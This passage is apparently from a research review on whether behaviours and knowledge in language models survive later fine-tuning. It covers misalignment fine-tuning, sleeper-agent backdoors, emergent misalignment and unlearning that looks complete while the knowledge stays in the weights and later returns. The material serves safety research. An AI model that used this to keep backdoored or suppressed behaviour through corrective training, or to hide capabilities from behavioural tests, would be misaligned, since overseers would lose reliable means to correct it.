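A behaviour that applies across many subjects might be harder to remove by training on one of them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used RL to reward 15 traits, including honesty, caution and openness to correction, in conversations from 12 fields such as medicine and law. These conversations made up 5% of the RL data. They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice and compared it with a model given the same fine-tuning but no RL beforehand.

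| Test | Fall without RL | Fall with RL on broad traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Earlier RL made little difference on the two health tests, where the bad medical advice in the new data directly contradicted the behaviour. It helped much more on the other three tests, which the advice could affect only if its influence spread to other subjects.

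The comparison can't show that breadth was the cause, because the other model had no RL. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, a large amount of RL on ordinary tasks might entrench good behaviour just as well. Rewarding the same traits in only one field, with the same total amount of RL, would test breadth more fairly.

They did give both models the same amount of RL in a related experiment, which changed the prompt instead of the weights. A prompt telling the model to give poor medical guidance lowered the average health score by 0.25 after ordinary RL, but by only 0.12 after RL that included the beneficial traits. The second model had received rewards for good behaviour that the first had not, so breadth was again not the only difference between them. Still, resistance to changes in the input and resistance to further training again improved together.

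### What a memory account predicted in advance

The clearest advance prediction from the outer-product memory is that new data do the most damage when their prompts resemble the old ones and their answers conflict. Hiratani's analysis of linear networks implies the same. The rapid reversals in Ji and colleagues' experiments and the large drop on the health tests at OpenAI both fit this prediction. The account doesn't predict how many contrary examples are needed to cause the damage. Bach and colleagues' result fits it only loosely, because they measured the size of the gradients and not whether the examples conflicted with refusals.

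Codes that Liang and colleagues taught with 53 templates tolerated more noise than codes taught with one. This suggests that varied training should protect a behaviour when later training only shifts the hidden states. In Takeda and colleagues' theory, similar memories also support one another under drift. Nobody has cleanly tested the prediction about varied training on a behaviour. The midtraining result agrees with both the noise finding and the theory, but the experiment changed too many other things to count as a test.

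The memory account makes a weaker prediction about the effect of the amount of training. More examples should increase the answer margin, and Kaplan and colleagues' forgetting law implies that a larger margin takes longer to overcome. But the gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident, so each further example adds less. This could help explain why the sleeper agent with the fewest training tokens was not the most fragile, but not why it was the most durable. The memory account doesn't predict elasticity at all. Pre-training data stop affecting the weights once pre-training ends, although the associations learned from them can still determine the output when a newer association weakens.

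The outer-product account cannot explain effects of timing, because the memory is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. Feng and colleagues' explanation uses a closely related idea, since a feature that later data never activate is like a key with no overlap. But they developed their theory to explain a benefit they had already observed, and it depends on how a network learns its features, which a memory with fixed keys does not model.

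Breadth could make a behaviour either more or less likely to survive further training. A broad behaviour has many consistent examples to reinforce it, which should help it survive drift. But it also applies to many more prompts, so later data are more likely to overlap with it and contradict it somewhere. The account fits the OpenAI result after the fact, but it would have fitted the opposite result too. Making a prediction would require measuring in advance how much the later prompts overlap with those that taught the behaviour, and how often their answers agree.

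## Behaviours that disappear while what supports them remains

Further training can stop a behaviour in two ways. It can erase what the behaviour depends on, such as a stored association or the hidden states that distinguish one kind of prompt from another. Or it can suppress the behaviour while leaving everything that supports it in place. A suppressed behaviour may return after very little training, as the sleeper agent's misbehaviour did once the model, which had been trained to talk like a pirate, learned to talk normally again.

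### Removing rules from a grammar

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured suppression and erasure separately in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They used an artificial grammar so that they knew exactly what the model had learned. Each sequence starts from one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols, further rules replace each of those, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment every symbol has six possible pairs, which act as synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so a valid sequence can be traced back to its rules in only one way. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences.

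They trained small transformers, with 12.6 million parameters, to predict the next token, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six rules for each symbol. The fine-tuning data contained no new rules and no explicit penalty for using the other three, which never appeared in it.

Luo and colleagues measured suppression, where the model stops using a deleted rule, by having it write sequences and counting how often the rule appeared. To measure erasure, where the model no longer knows that two pairs are synonyms, they took a sequence, swapped one pair for a deleted synonym and compared the model's final hidden states just before the last token. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats the two pairs as synonyms. They also tested whether the model could predict the last token when the earlier part of the sequence used deleted rules.

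The model quickly went from using deleted rules half the time to almost never, at all four levels. For orders of magnitude more training steps, its hidden states stayed nearly the same for synonyms, and its predictions from deleted rules stayed close to the best possible. During this period, the model did not start writing deleted rules when it saw them. Given half a sequence that used some of them, it usually produced a correct second half with the rules it had kept. The hidden states and predictions later deteriorated at about the same time.

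### Why erasure takes longer

The proposed explanation for the fast stage is that fine-tuning changes the model's predictions in proportion to how far the new data differ from the old. For a rule at level $\ell$, the typical difference in a next-token probability is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k^{-\ell}-r^{-\ell}}{v}},$$

where $v$ is the number of symbols, $r$ the original number of rules per symbol and $k$ the number kept. The term $r^{-\ell}$ is the smaller of the two, and Luo and colleagues leave it out. If a smaller difference takes proportionally longer to learn, then with three rules kept, suppression should take about $\sqrt3\approx1.7$ times as long at each higher level. The measured times fit this. The derivation assumes that the model only reweights fixed features, however, and a version of the transformer restricted in roughly this way matched the real timing only at the lowest level.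 Why the rule also works higher up is still an open question.

The slow stage seems to come from noise. Once the model has stopped using the deleted rules, nothing in the data systematically preserves or damages their hidden states, but each batch is a random sample that pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. The Adam optimiser moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, so a weight moves about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps in a consistent direction but only about $\eta\sqrt t$ if the directions are random. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make suppression take 10 times as many steps and erasure 100 times as many. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates spanning a factor of ten, and both predictions held.

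Two further experiments support this account. In the first, the loss no longer lowered the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the hidden states deteriorated on the same schedule, so continued suppression did not cause the deterioration. In the second, a constant pull towards the pre-trained weights did not slow the suppression, but it delayed the erasure, and a strong enough pull prevented erasure for the whole run. A model can therefore stop showing a behaviour almost completely and keep what supports it, as long as something holds the weights near their starting point.

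The same pattern appeared in a 34-million-parameter model trained on passages that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its hidden states continued to distinguish real French sentences from shuffled ones until about step 100, when that difference began to fade. Retraining on both languages restored French immediately if it started before that point, and much more slowly if it started later. In code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to prefer one formatting style, the loss of the behaviour and the loss of the internal difference happened at separate times only in some cases.

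These results concern training that narrows what a model does. When the researchers instead replaced the rules at one level with newly drawn ones, the model changed differently. It first lost its ability to predict from long contexts, then slowly relearned it. Editing a model to place Milan in Greece is more like replacing rules than narrowing behaviour, so the two timescales may not apply to edited facts.

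### A weight edit that outlasts its effect

The reverse can also happen, with a change to the weights staying in place after its effect on behaviour has gone. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, the researchers edited five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to give shorter answers. They compared average hidden states for prompts with and without an instruction to be brief, and took the difference as a direction $d$ of length 1. They then strengthened this direction in matrices that write to the residual stream:

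$$W'=W+a\,dd^{\top}W.$$

With $a=0.5$, whatever the matrix used to add along $d$ becomes half as large again. The strength $a$ varied between layers.

The researchers tested the models on 300 questions, each with an instruction to answer briefly. They then ran SFT on about 262,000 general examples and calculated how much of the shortening remained.

| Model | Original length (tokens) | After the edit | After SFT | Effect kept |
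|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 118% |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 122% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 29% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −3% |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 73% |

Qwen3-14B's answers were short to begin with, so losing most of the effect lengthened them by only about 10 tokens. SOLAR lost the whole effect. The researchers argue that an edit fades more when the training data conflict with it, but all five models trained on the same data, so differences between the models must matter too. They also don't report how SFT alone changes answer length in unedited models, so it is hard to tell how much of each change is due to the edit fading. After reinforcement learning on different data, every model kept at least 95% of the effect. An edit to a safety-related behaviour lost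 more of its effect in SFT than the brevity edit did, though SFT again undid almost none of the weight change.

To measure how much of the edit was undone, they compared how strongly the matrices write along $d$ at each stage:

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{SFT}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\top}W'\rVert}{\lVert d^{\top}W\rVert-\lVert d^{\top}W'\rVert}.$$

A $\rho$ of 0 means the edit is as strong as when they made it, and 1 means the original strength is back. The average was 0.4% over all their experiments and 0.04% for brevity after SFT. SOLAR's answers returned to their original length with at most 0.1% of the edit undone. Since $\rho$ compares only magnitudes, it could miss a change of direction, so they also measured how far the whole weight update pointed back towards the original matrix. By that measure, no run undid more than 0.79% of the edit.

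The behaviour can return because the edited matrix only multiplies its input. Suppose that $a=0.5$ and a layer added 2 units along the brevity direction before the edit and 3 after it. If training changes the earlier layers so that the original matrix would have added only 1.33 units, the edited matrix adds 2 again, even though it has not changed. Later layers could also become less sensitive to the direction. The researchers did not trace which of these changes occurred in the models.

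The tiny values of $\rho$ are less surprising than they look. When the trained behaviour was brevity, SFT changed the weights along the steering direction by only about 1.35% of their original size. Even if that whole change had directly opposed the edit, it would have undone less than 3% of an edit with $a=0.5$. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training avoids reversing edits, but it does show that a behaviour can come back without a reversal, and that an edit still intact in the weights may no longer work.

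### Old hidden states still work

If fine-tuning mostly redirects existing machinery, the later layers of a fine-tuned model should still respond to the hidden states of the model it came from, its precursor. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found that, across 13 pairs of models, fine-tuned models tended to return to their precursor's behaviour when their later layers received the precursor's hidden states for the same prompt. In most cases they still wrote fluently. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect, so disruption alone does not explain it.

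This compatibility can also help repair a model. Hidden states from before a harmful fine-tuning run suppressed both emergent misalignment and backdoors (behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt). The compatibility isn't a fixed property of fine-tuning, since Sharma and Trivedi trained a model to keep its newer behaviour much better.

Even if the old behaviour returns, fine-tuning may have changed the later layers as well as the earlier ones, but not enough for them to override what they receive. When a model recovers "unlearned" knowledge this way, the precursor's hidden states may have supplied knowledge that the fine-tuned model no longer holds. A separate test that used only the unlearned model recovered part of the knowledge, so some of it had stayed.

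### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to erase information, so their failures are especially informative. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. Accuracy on the tested facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining never supplied these facts, so the models can't have relearned them from it, and the information must still have been in the weights.

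In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found both reversible and irreversible forgetting in one model, Yi-6B, after 100 successive requests to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. In the table, "kept material" means text the model was supposed to keep predicting well.

| Unlearning | Removed material: before, after, relearned | Kept material: before, after, relearned |
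|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% |
| Six times higher | 78.9%, 0.0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% |

Accuracy right after unlearning was very low in both cases, so it did little to distinguish them. The hidden states differed more clearly. Before any relearning, they had moved about 12 units on average in the first case and 133 in the second. The second case was irreversible, but it was hardly a success because the model lost everything else as well. A more selective method cut accuracy on the removed material to 27.8%. Training on unrelated data then raised it only to 31.5%, though this is a gentler test than retraining on the removed material.

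The distance that weights move during unlearning poorly predicts whether knowledge will return. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared 30 unlearned models and found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between distance moved and knowledge recovered. The correlation was −0.78 for a score of whether the changes fell on weights that matter more for the removed material than for the rest. Their explanation, which resembles the key-overlap rule, is that training on other material barely changes weights whose inputs are active only for the removed material, so edits to those weights should survive.

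Researchers can watch the recovery directly in very small networks. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on logical formulas, so that each learned clause could be read from the weights. After two common unlearning methods, the networks no longer detected the target clause, but the weights that encoded it had hardly changed direction. Training only on other clauses restored detection in 46% of runs with one method and 83% with the other. The weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during unlearning, unlike those in the brevity experiment. The size of the edit could explain the difference, since unlearning had changed these weights only slightly, whereas the brevity edit was large compared with the SFT that followed.

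### Selecting a basin or removing it

The three-pattern memory used earlier illustrates what suppression would mean in terms of basins. Its patterns are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, and at $\beta=10$ the cue $(0.6,0.4)$ leads to the first. If an edit shifts every cue by $(-0.15,0.15)$ before retrieval starts, this cue becomes $(0.45,0.55)$ and leads to the second pattern. The original cue also leads to the second pattern if a different edit deletes the first pattern and leaves the cue unchanged.

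Testing only this cue cannot distinguish the two edits. After the shift, the first pattern still has its basin, and a small change to the cue is enough to reach it, whereas after the deletion the memory would have to learn the pattern again. An edit can therefore change which existing behaviour a model selects without removing any. If attention steers hidden states among basins that the MLPs shape, as Liang and colleagues propose, then changes to attention alone could do this.

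This picture explains why suppressed abilities return so quickly and why a precursor's hidden states bring back its behaviour. It also suggests another interpretation of elasticity, that later training uncovers behaviours alignment had only suppressed. However, most of this evidence shows only that something remains stored, which would also be true of a lookup table with a switch in front of it. None of these experiments tested whether nearby hidden states converge, as they would in a basin.

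Some results already count against selection as a general account. In Wen and Zhang's experiments, the original answers rarely came back after later training erased the edited facts. They should have come back if the edits had only steered the model away from intact memories. In the grammar experiments, selection describes the early stage well but fails once the hidden states have drifted. Selection would also be wrong for the brevity edit if SOLAR's long answers depend on newly built components, which could be tested by disabling the components that controlled answer length in the original model.

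### Why behavioural tests are not enough

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made the clearest comparison between models that behave alike. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

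They also trained a new, randomly initialised network to match the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The result was the same when they tried to remove multiplication and division instead. The models learned at different speeds because they started from different weights, a difference that could not be seen in their outputs. The match was not perfect, so a finer test might have found some trace of Korean, but an ordinary benchmark would not.

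*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why limiting what a model's outputs reveal does not limit what its hidden states contain. The last part of the model can fail to use information that the earlier part still computes. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) looked for such information in the intermediate layers and concluded that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress it.

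Models in the same weight basin can still differ in how much they reveal about their training data. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, followed a path through weight space between two unlearned models. Scores for forgetting and for retained knowledge hardly changed along it, but a measure of this leakage swung between −100 and +100. On the straight line from an original model to its unlearned version, word-for-word repetition disappeared before the underlying knowledge did, so a test that checks only for repeated text could indicate success while the knowledge remains.

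A classifier may find information in a model's hidden states that the model no longer uses. The grammar experiments avoided this problem by checking that the model could still make predictions from deleted rules. Researchers can also compare the edited model with one that never learned the behaviour. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies this standard to harmless later training. Such training should not restore the removed content in a model retrained without that content, but it often does in an unlearned model.

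If a model relearns a behaviour faster than a new network learns it, that is good evidence that the behaviour was suppressed, but slow relearning is weaker evidence that it was erased. Luo and colleagues retrained their models on the full grammar in a test with a single run. The rules at the three upper levels at first came back much faster than a new network could learn them. The lowest-level rules took longer to return than a new network needed to learn them, even while the hidden states were intact, because retraining first had to undo the suppression.
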